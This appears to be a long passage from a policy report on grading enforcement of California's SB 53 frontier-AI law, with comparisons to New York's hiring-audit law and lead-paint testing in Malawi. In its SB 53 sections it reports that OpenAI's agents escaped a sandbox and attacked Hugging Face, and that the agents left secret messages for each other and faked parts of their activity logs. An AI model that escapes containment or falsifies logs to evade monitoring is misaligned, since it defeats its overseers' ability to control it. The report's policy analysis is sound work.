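In March the subcommittee's staff recommended putting off a decision on both requests. On 28 May the subcommittee voted on 105 budget items for public safety and the courts. Its record shows that all of them passed, but lists them only by number. Because a vote in favour can also adopt a staff recommendation to change or reject a request, the amounts the agencies finally received are unconfirmed. A grader should enter these figures as proposals until they can be checked against the enacted budget.

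Even if the legislature approved everything, the requests cover nothing before July 2026, six months after companies' duties began.

The proposed sum for the Office of Emergency Services looks small. The Assembly floor analysis had estimated that the office's work might cost low millions of dollars a year. The same budget proposed slightly more, three positions and $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. Still, if six large developers each sent a summary every three months, the office would receive only 24 a year, plus any incident reports. Two people may be enough to read those carefully, but they could not test the companies' claims.

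The quality of the staff also matters. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report that Ziosi helped to write, notes that another member of its writing group, Michael Chen, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services. In a team this small, one person who knows the field well could make a real difference. (Two other contributors now work for Anthropic and OpenAI, which readers should bear in mind when the report discusses how to regulate those companies.)

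The request for the Department of Justice is larger than the floor analysis had suggested, which put the cost of hiring enforcement staff at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the final budget included the eight positions, enforcement of SB 53 was funded by the definition used here, at least for the duties that carry a penalty. The grade for enforcement capacity depends heavily on this budget line, which most accounts of the law don't mention.

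### What the last amendments removed

As written, SB 53 was easier to enforce in July 2025 than when the governor signed it. The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis describes the earlier draft and the changes the committee was about to make. Comparing that analysis with the September text shows what the sponsors lost in the final two months.

| Provision | July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
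| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Always reportable | Reportable if death or injury results |
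| A model that deceives its developer | Reportable unless a test was designed to elicit the deception | The same, but the deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Risks from internal use | Companies publish their assessments | Companies send the state confidential summaries |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Most of the changes weakened the bill, although the lower casualty figure widened the definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the final vote. The committee says legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

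The audits were the most visible loss. They would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols, which the Office of Emergency Services cannot easily see. But they would not have begun until 2030, because the committee wanted to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Dropping them did not change what the state could learn in 2026, while the shorter list of reportable incidents mattered much sooner.

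### The Hugging Face test

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the privacy committee that the July break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. To see why, a grader has to go through the four kinds of critical safety incident in the act:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results. Nobody reported any deaths or injuries from the break-in.
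- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The act sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No account of the attack describes harm on that scale.
- The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured. OpenAI plainly lost control, but nobody was hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

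Only the fourth kind is open to debate, since it does not require an injury. The act excludes evaluations only in the deception category, and only if they are designed to elicit deception. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, which is not obviously a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI.

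There is some evidence of deception. According to Mission Local, METR, an AI research nonprofit, found in an independent report that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. METR published its findings in late August, after the hearing. A lawyer could argue that faking logs is a deceptive way to defeat monitoring, and that the break-in showed a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that breaking into one company's servers falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Snow's answer is the view of the office that receives the reports, but a court could interpret the law's wording differently.

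This case would have been much easier under the July 2025 draft, which counted loss of control if it caused damage to money or property rights. A company that had to shut down and investigate an intrusion would have a good argument that it had suffered such damage. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, but his July 2025 draft is the closer comparison.

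A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That limit is reasonable as a general rule, because an office with two positions could be overwhelmed by reports of stolen passwords, but it is harder to defend when a frontier model escapes its developer's control and attacks another company. The legislature found that timely reports let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. A definition that usually requires death or injury does not serve that purpose well.

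On the state's reading, OpenAI broke no reporting duty, so its failure to file a report reflects a gap in the law's coverage (the second of the six questions) rather than non-compliance or a failure of enforcement. More staff would not have closed that gap. Mission Local reports that the act also did not cover several incidents disclosed later, including ones at Anthropic and Meta and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents. A grader can roughly measure coverage by listing the serious incidents that became public in a year and counting how many the reporting duty covered. On this account, the count for loss-of-control incidents in 2026 is zero.

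That number applies only to incident reporting. The act also requires a large developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to follow what it wrote. The attorney general could still ask whether OpenAI had followed its framework before and during the test.

### What officials did next

Other officials acted without relying on SB 53. On 3 August, a week before the hearing, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, asked it to stop running tests of this kind until it could show it could control them, and demanded that it not punish employees who reported wrongdoing.

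California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not sign the letter, which never mentions SB 53. The letter is a warning, not a lawsuit or a finding, but it gave OpenAI a strong legal reason to keep its records, since destroying them could bring sanctions in a later case. Bonta announced his own investigation and sued OpenAI in November.

Governor Newsom responded with an executive order in September. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the order convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and study how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. It also directed agencies to speed up work on two newly signed auditing laws.

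One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes these organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. The other, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an early version of the bill, says it sets minimum standards for audits that other state laws call for. Both bills could help build the auditing industry that legislators thought was missing in 2025, although a register does not by itself require OpenAI or anyone else to hire an auditor.

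The state published its recommendations on 18 November 2026. They would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These proposals address weaknesses in SB 53 on each of the first four questions, but they would still need a penalty and a budget. *Trust but Verify*, published eight days earlier, identified some of the same gaps, saying that California would need better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. Governor Newsom announced the recommendations under a heading claiming that the state's framework "is getting even stronger", but they are not binding. He leaves office in January 2027, so it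 will largely be up to his successor and the legislature to turn them into law. For now, a campaign that asked for these powers should record them at the agenda stage.

### Four laws on the same questions

Other governments have also chosen this kind of law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks, and lists New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 alongside California's SB 53. The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". In the table, "unconfirmed" marks an entry that a grader would still have to check against the statute, the budget or an official announcement.

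| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Implement and publish a framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | Unconfirmed | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
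| Who can detect a breach | Office of Emergency Services through reports, protected employees | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Unconfirmed | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Who can act | Attorney general | Attorney general | Unconfirmed | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Unconfirmed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
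| Staff and money | Ten positions proposed, final budget unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| State of enforcement | In force since January 2026, no penalty confirmed | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Unconfirmed | Duties since August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026, no fine confirmed |

The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, which Mondaq published in April 2026. Until the act takes effect, a grader can assess the powers it grants but not how the state uses them. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's 15 days, although its value depends on which incidents it covers.

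Enforcement powers differ most between Europe and the American states. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, the Commission can also examine a model for itself. On paper, campaigners won much more enforcement capacity in Brussels than in Sacramento. But the Commission has held its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and large fines deter companies only if they expect officials to impose them.

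One state's law may also change what companies do in another state. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard among California, New York and Illinois wherever they operate. If so, a company might improve its reporting in California because of a deadline in New York. Before using this prediction, a grader should look for a company that applied the stricter rule where the law did not require it.

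### Enforcement by other means

A supporter of SB 53 could object that these questions set too high a standard for a disclosure law. In a letter quoted in the Assembly floor analysis, Anthropic said it expected the shared requirement itself to keep competing companies open about risks. Customers, journalists and courts may already have reasons to act on what companies disclose, so the law may not need a powerful regulator.

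The events of 2026 offer some support for this. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in becoming public, attorneys general had written to OpenAI, legislators had held a hearing, and OpenAI was calling for SB 53 to be stronger. A regulator with a large staff might not have moved as fast. But the information came from Hugging Face, which detected and announced the intrusion, and then from OpenAI, which disclosed its part, rather than through SB 53. Even when an incident is reportable under the law, KQED points out, the company has to tell the state but not the public.

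Publicity also depends on how much a company lets outsiders see. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, could investigate because OpenAI invited them. It limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Their report was still valuable, but a company can withdraw an invitation, which it cannot do with an audit required by law.

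Other statutes may be a better substitute. A safety framework is a public promise, and a company that breaks it may have misled its customers. Consumer-protection lawyers could then rely on the framework, which SB 53 requires the company to publish, even if nobody ever sued under SB 53. These cases need money too. California's Unfair Competition Law Fund pays for consumer-protection cases and receives penalties from them. The Senate budget agenda projected that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27, after the state borrowed $280 million from it for general spending. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027–28. Until then, lawyers who rely on other statutes may be as short of money as a new AI office would be.

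Whistleblowers and customers could help enforce the law with less public money. An employee who knows the law protects her may report a skipped test before the model reaches the public. A bank that buys AI services could refuse to sign a contract until the developer has published its risk assessment. Both are plausible, but a grader needs evidence that such reports and refusals happened.

For each of these routes, the evidence should show that the law provided information or protection, that somebody used it, and that a company then acted differently. For publicity, the evidence could be that a company published a missing assessment, or delayed a release, soon after outsiders compared its conduct with its framework. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI could become such a case if OpenAI changed something because of it. For other statutes, the evidence could be a complaint or settlement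 that quotes a framework published under SB 53. For customers, it would be contract terms that require the act's reports, or a sale that a developer lost because it had not published one.

Evidence about whistleblowers may arrive sooner. Each year from January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and the governor anonymised information about the employee reports his office has reviewed. The number of reports alone would be weak evidence, since employees at a company with good internal channels may make few outside reports. An account of a report that led to an investigation and then a change at the company would be much stronger evidence.

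The grader should decide in advance what would count against these substitutes. A fair test would be to list the omissions that outsiders have documented under SB 53 and check each one after six months. If companies had corrected most of them without a lawsuit, and corrected similar omissions less often in places without such a law, the supporters' case would be strong. If most remained, and no customer, employee or court had acted on them, the law would need a regulator.

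## Measuring whether companies comply and change what they do

A grader should check every duty in a law in the same way, but more fully, as one would list the omissions that outsiders have documented and check them again six months later. This requires no legal powers. The grader records what companies did before the law, lists the duties that an outsider can observe and chooses which companies to examine. Two people then check each company separately against a written rule and repeat the check at fixed intervals. Most serious mistakes come from a missing baseline or a vague rule.

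### The baseline

An evaluator who starts counting companies' safety practices only after a law takes effect will credit the law with everything companies were already doing. For SB 53 this error would be large, because Anthropic and OpenAI each published a first safety framework in 2023, two years before the governor signed the bill. To show that the companies changed what they do, the evaluator would have to find something in the 2026 versions, or in how the companies applied them, that was missing before.

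Companies may adjust while a bill is pending, so it is better to take two baselines, one from before the bill is introduced and one from just before it takes effect. Evaluators can often reconstruct both from web archives. If the frameworks improved between the two dates, the pending bill may have been the reason, and the campaign may deserve some credit.

Even a good baseline cannot separate the law's effect from a general trend, so the grader also needs data on companies that the law does not cover. Suppose that covered developers disclosed an average of six items out of ten in their model reports before the law and nine afterwards, while other developers went from four to six. The covered developers gained three items and the others gained two, so the law might account for one. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the law, which is doubtful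 when one group is a handful of very rich companies and the other is mostly start-ups. The smaller companies may also have copied the larger ones' reports, in which case the estimate would understate the law's effect.

### Turning duties into a checklist

An outsider can observe some of SB 53's duties much better than others.

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
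| Publish a safety framework | Whether the document was online on a given date | Passages the company redacted |
| Publish material changes within 30 days, with a justification | Differences between archived versions | The day the company changed its procedure |
| Publish a report with each new model | The dates of the release and the report | Whether the report is accurate |
| Summarise risk assessments and outside evaluators' part in them | Whether the report covers each item | Results that the summary omits |
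| Report critical safety incidents | Very little, since the reports are confidential | Whether there was an incident and whether the company reported it |
| Follow the framework | Promises that leave a public trace | Most of the company's internal work |

A grader can check every company that counts as a large frontier developer, because there are so few. When a law covers thousands of businesses, the grader needs a random sample, because companies that appear in the news or answer emails are unlikely to be typical.

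Each duty then needs a rule that a stranger could apply. "The company published a report on the model" is too loose, since two people could disagree about whether a blog post or a report published a week late counts. A usable rule would list what the document must contain and require it to be on the company's website when customers first get access to the model. The possible answers should be "met", "not met", "does not apply" and "cannot tell", because people will guess if "cannot tell" isn't an option.

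Two people should apply the rule without seeing each other's answers. If what they are looking for is rare, their overall rate of agreement can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two people check the same 100 employers for a notice and each finds it at five, but only two employers are on both lists. They agree on 94% of employers, because neither found a notice at 92 of them, but they agree on only two of the eight where at least one of them found a notice.

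A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Two people who each said "yes" at random 5% of the time would agree on 90.5% of employers. The observed agreement was 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Perfect agreement would score 1, so 0.37 is poor. The remedy is to find out why the two people disagreed, rewrite the rule and check all the employers again.

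### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is probably the best-measured AI law with weak enforcement. It covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must pay an independent auditor to check it every year for race and gender bias, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city passed the law in 2021. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, says enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

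That autumn, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices for a study reported in *Null Compliance* (2024). The researchers started with employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, then added leading internship providers and employers they had found in a pilot study of posted audits. They removed businesses with no plausible connection to New York and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might.

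| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

Other graders could copy several of the study's methods. In the first stage, two students checked each employer, although there was less overlap later. The researchers told students to record anything that might be relevant, then reviewed the evidence and removed what did not fit. This review was essential because only 31% of the possible audit reports that students found were actually audit reports. The researchers also asked employers to correct mistakes. Of the 26 that replied, two supplied audit reports that the search had missed.

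The sample included employers that recruit at Cornell, which mostly offer professional jobs, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. Adding employers from the pilot study probably raised the rate, because the pilot had looked for employers with posted audits. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The study also had no baseline from before the law. This matters little for counting posted audits, because few employers would have published them voluntarily, but it is a much bigger problem for measuring changes in bias, since nobody knows how fair the same tools were in 2022.

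Gerchick (2025) and co-authors later collected 44 public audit reports by early November 2024. They looked for every public report they could find, while the Cornell students checked a fixed list of employers, so the increase from 18 to 44 doesn't show that compliance grew. Measuring a trend would require checking the same 391 employers again with the same rule.

### When a missing notice proves nothing

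An employer with no audit on its website may have had no duty to post one, so the researchers reject the conclusion that 95% of employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software's score is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human judgement. This means the law can cover one company and not another that uses identical software, and each company decides for itself whether it is covered.

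*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but be keeping it private, may have told candidates by email or post, or may have put the document where nobody can find it. Only some of these are breaches, and they all look the same to an outsider. The public can therefore count the companies that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

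The search did not establish how many employers the law covered, so the compliance rate is unknown. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted audits. The rate was 5% if the law covered all 267, but 70% if it covered only 20, including those 14. Even some of the 14 may not have been covered, since a cautious employer may post an audit that the law does not require. The researchers found one employer that had published an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law.

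A grader should therefore report the number of documents found and the number of companies checked, and give a compliance rate only if other evidence establishes which companies the law covers. A job advertisement or a software vendor's customer list might show that an employer uses a scoring tool, although it would not show how much weight the employer gives the score. A better-drafted law would help more. The researchers suggest covering any tool that produces a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and requiring employers to put every audit in one public repository.

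The employers' replies show why compliance and changed practice need separate entries. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. A count of posted audits would leave this company out, even though it made a larger change than many companies that posted one. The change may or may not have helped its applicants, since the people who replaced the software may be more or less biased than it was.

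The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Each gives impact ratios, which compare how often different groups get through a stage of hiring. If 40% of men and 30% of women pass, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

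An employer has a good reason to hide a bad result, because a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination suit, which might cost the employer far more than the city's penalties. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding results, but their data were consistent with it. The same could happen with safety disclosures. If a frank account of a model's dangers can be used against a developer in court, developers may be least willing to write the most informative reports, and a grader who reads only what is public will think the industry is safer than it is.

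### When the enforcer's count is wrong

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 and concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective".

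This was, in effect, a second person checking the same documents, and it is a good argument for having one. According to the law firm, the department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help. The problems concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. (They write for a consultancy that sells help with these audits, so it gains if employers worry about enforcement.)

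The auditors counted 17 potential problems, and one company can have several, so the figure does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The result also cannot represent employers in general, because all 32 had already published something. The Cornell search checked whether companies had published documents, while the Comptroller's review assessed whether those documents were adequate, so a company could pass the first check and fail the second.

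The number of complaints was no better a guide. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints by the time it was published, and the Comptroller found that the volume had stayed extremely low. But when the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The low number of complaints therefore can't be taken as a sign that employers were complying.

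The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller's auditors had found. The auditors also found that the law allows proactive enforcement, which the department rarely used, whereas *Null Compliance* had described the department as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative.

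### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

When a law requires disclosure, evaluators can at least check whether the documents exist. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write, and the first public dispute over that duty shows how hard it is to judge compliance. In February 2026, seven months before its complaint about missing risk assessments, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

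Nolan (2026) reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards in case such models deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

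OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, it had said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

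The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure the new one fell short. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode has an interest in showing that the law has force, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that it complied.

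The grade depends on two questions, and outsiders cannot settle either with confidence.

| What the framework meant | Whether the model had long-range autonomy | Result if the safeguards were missing |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk is enough | Irrelevant | Breach |
| Both conditions are necessary | Yes | Breach |
| Both conditions are necessary | No | No breach |

It would help with the first question to set a rule in advance that the grader uses only text that was public the day before a release, and ignores any explanation given with the model or later. Otherwise a company could settle every dispute by explaining what it had meant. Even with this rule, two careful people could read unclear wording differently. The second question depends on tests that OpenAI chose, ran and interpreted, and that it describes as proxies. On this evidence, the grader should enter "cannot tell" and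 note that an official interpretation of the framework or an independent test of the model's autonomy would change the entry.

Officials have not supplied either. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. At the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks. Its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), mentions that the office is monitoring whether the industry complies "with California laws", but names neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. The lawsuit that followed in November concerns the Hugging Face attack.

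None of this resolves the Midas Project's complaint, but the lawsuit could still produce useful evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". If the case goes far enough for OpenAI to hand over internal records, those records may show how closely its staff followed the framework.

### Why self-written plans reward vagueness

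The dispute points to a broader problem with laws that require companies to follow their own plans. The company writes the standard, can change it later, and holds most of the evidence about whether it complied.

Ranking companies by compliance can put a less careful company above a more careful one. For example, one company might promise "appropriate testing" and test each model for two days, while another promises 30 days of outside testing and once releases a model after 25. Only the second has broken its plan, although it is plainly more careful. Its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less next year.

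The grader can reduce this problem by recording how strict a framework is separately from whether the company complied with it. Before looking at any conduct, two people should go through each framework and mark the promises that an outsider could find broken, which are those with a number, a date, a named test or a stated consequence. The grader then reports how many such promises there are and what share the company kept. Reporting that a company kept all three of its checkable promises, or eighteen of twenty, is more informative than reporting 100% or 90%.

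It also helps to keep the list of promises from the first framework and track each one. A company that made 20 checkable promises in 2025, broke eight and deleted those eight from its plan in 2027 would have a perfect record under the new text, but the original list would show 12 out of 20 kept and eight withdrawn. Some withdrawals will be sensible, because tests go out of date. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, which should give the grader a stated reason to assess, at least when the company admits that a change is material. OpenAI, for example, called its statement about GPT-5.3-Codex a clarification.

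### Policies that don't reach practice

For half a century, sociologists have studied the gap between the policies organisations adopt and what they do. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because the people around them expect it, and that these policies bring legitimacy whether or not they improve the work. When a policy gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps the policy on paper and carries on working as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and thought it most likely to last where nobody inspects closely, as is usually the case when a law is not enforced.

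Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy, but it does little for the goal that justified it. They argued that the second form becomes more common as outside pressure for monitoring grows, because organisations that can no longer ignore a policy may still satisfy it with activity that achieves little. Stronger enforcement could therefore raise a law's compliance figures without making anyone safer.

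An outsider can test for policy–practice decoupling only if a company's promise can be checked against evidence the company doesn't control. Suppose a framework promises that independent evaluators will examine each major model before release. The outsider can ask the evaluators when they got access and compare those dates with the release dates. If two of the last five models were released before the evaluators had seen them, the company's practice doesn't match its policy. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may refuse to answer, and the outsider should record that result as "cannot tell".

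To detect means–ends decoupling, outsiders have to measure the danger itself, because the company is already doing what it promised. If a developer's safety tests are meant to stop its models from helping people build weapons, independent researchers could give the same set of dangerous requests to versions released before and after the testing began. If the later versions refuse no more often and give equally useful help, the tests have not achieved their purpose. A weaker sign of decoupling is that test results never affect the company's decisions. If a company has published worrying results for ten models and released all ten on schedule and unaltered, its testing is probably not protecting anyone, though it may have made fixes it has not disclosed.

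Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, explained how courts can come to accept compliance that changes little. She argued, most fully in *Working Law* (2016), that employers respond to vague laws by creating visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices. Managers and lawyers work out what these structures should do, usually in ways that suit the organisation. Over time, judges come to treat the structures as evidence that an employer obeys the law, without closely examining whether they reduce discrimination, and the companies' interpretation becomes part of the law. Edelman called the structures symbolic but accepted that some of them work. She objected to courts treating them as evidence of compliance without checking whether they did.

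To test for symbolic compliance, the grader reads each decision, letter or settlement and notes whether the official relied on the existence of a policy or on evidence of its results. It would fit Edelman's account if officials repeatedly closed cases because the company "has a framework in place", but it would count against the account if they demanded test records and made a finding about them.

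New York's hiring law shows some of the early signs. Some employers posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, apparently believing that this exempted them from the law. *Null Compliance* points out that it does not. The department may also have passed most of the 32 audits simply because they existed, but a shortage of staff or expertise would explain its lenient review equally well. Its reasons for passing each audit would show which explanation is right. In California, OpenAI's reading of its framework would become a case of this kind if the attorney general accepted that reading simply because the company had a framework and an internal advisory group to interpret it.

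### Measuring practice directly: lead paint in Malawi

All these checks are easier when an outsider can measure the practice without asking the company. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a nonprofit that campaigns against lead in paint, could do this in Malawi because hardware stores sold the paint.

Lead in paint can permanently damage children's brains, and Malawi has a mandatory standard that forbids lead paint. In November and December 2020, before pressing the government to act, LEEP visited more than 20 shops in three cities and bought 23 cans of household paint. LEEP's *Study Results* reports that the buyers looked for every main brand, found eight, and bought white, yellow and red from each, or the nearest colours. An accredited laboratory in the United States found that 57% of the cans contained more than 90 parts per million of lead, the maximum that the World Health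 Organization recommends, and that the worst can contained 17,000.

LEEP took the results to the Malawi Bureau of Standards, which committed to enforcing the rules. LEEP also helped the manufacturers find lead-free ingredients and suppliers. In September 2023 it returned with the bureau to Blantyre, one of the three cities, bought 20 cans, and tested them by the same method. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* includes the figure for every can, which makes it possible to compare several ways of measuring the change.

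| Measure | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All cans above 90 parts per million | 13 of 23 (57%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Same paints, lead detected (60 parts per million or more) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Same paints, above 90 parts per million | 7 of 15 (47%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Estimated market share of brands selling lead paint | 67% | 24% |

LEEP's summary reports the first two rows, leading with market share. The other two come from counting its published results. All four measures improved, but by very different amounts. Moving the cut-off from 60 to 90 parts per million halves the improvement among matched paints, because two cans in the first round had only 60 and 61. LEEP's cut-off of 60 is defensible, since Malawi's standard allows no lead at all and 60 was the lowest level the laboratory would report. But a grader who picked the cut-off after seeing the results could roughly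 choose how large the improvement appeared.

The market share fell so much mainly because of Rainbow Paints, which had about 45% of the market. It had sold a red paint with 17,000 parts per million of lead, but in 2023 the laboratory detected no lead in the company's samples. This change matters far more for children's exposure than a small brand's reformulation, so it is right to weight by sales. The weights are rough, because LEEP estimated them from conversations with manufacturers and sellers.

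Of the nine matched paints that contained lead the first time, four now had no detectable lead, one had less but still a high level, and four had more, including a yellow paint that went from 760 to 9,600 parts per million. A yellow paint from a brand that was not in the first study contained 27,000 parts per million. Of the five brands still using lead, one told LEEP that it had stopped since the test, and three publicly promised to stop. A grader should not count those four brands as having changed their practice until somebody tests their paint.

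The study has other limits. LEEP was measuring the effect of its own work, and its partner, the bureau, also had a reason to want good results. The study had no comparison country, so part of the change might have happened anyway. LEEP also offered technical help while the bureau was strengthening its enforcement, so the study cannot separate their effects. Still, the figures are better evidence of changed practice than anything available for SB 53, because the buyers took ordinary cans from shops, where manufacturers could not prepare special samples, and the laboratory results do not depend on how anyone interprets the word "ambiguous".

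Groups that grade AI companies can copy some of LEEP's method. They can buy access to a public model as ordinary customers, send it a fixed set of dangerous requests, save the answers, and repeat the test on the next version. They should record the date and version each time, since a developer can alter a model without changing its name. Unlike LEEP's shoppers, they would miss the risks from companies using models internally before release, because outsiders can't buy those models yet.

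## Grading voluntary commitments

Campaigns often count companies' voluntary commitments as wins, especially where legislators will not act. Three of the Malawian paint brands that still contained lead in 2023 publicly promised to stop using it, which the country's standard already required. AI companies have made many promises that no such standard requires them to keep.

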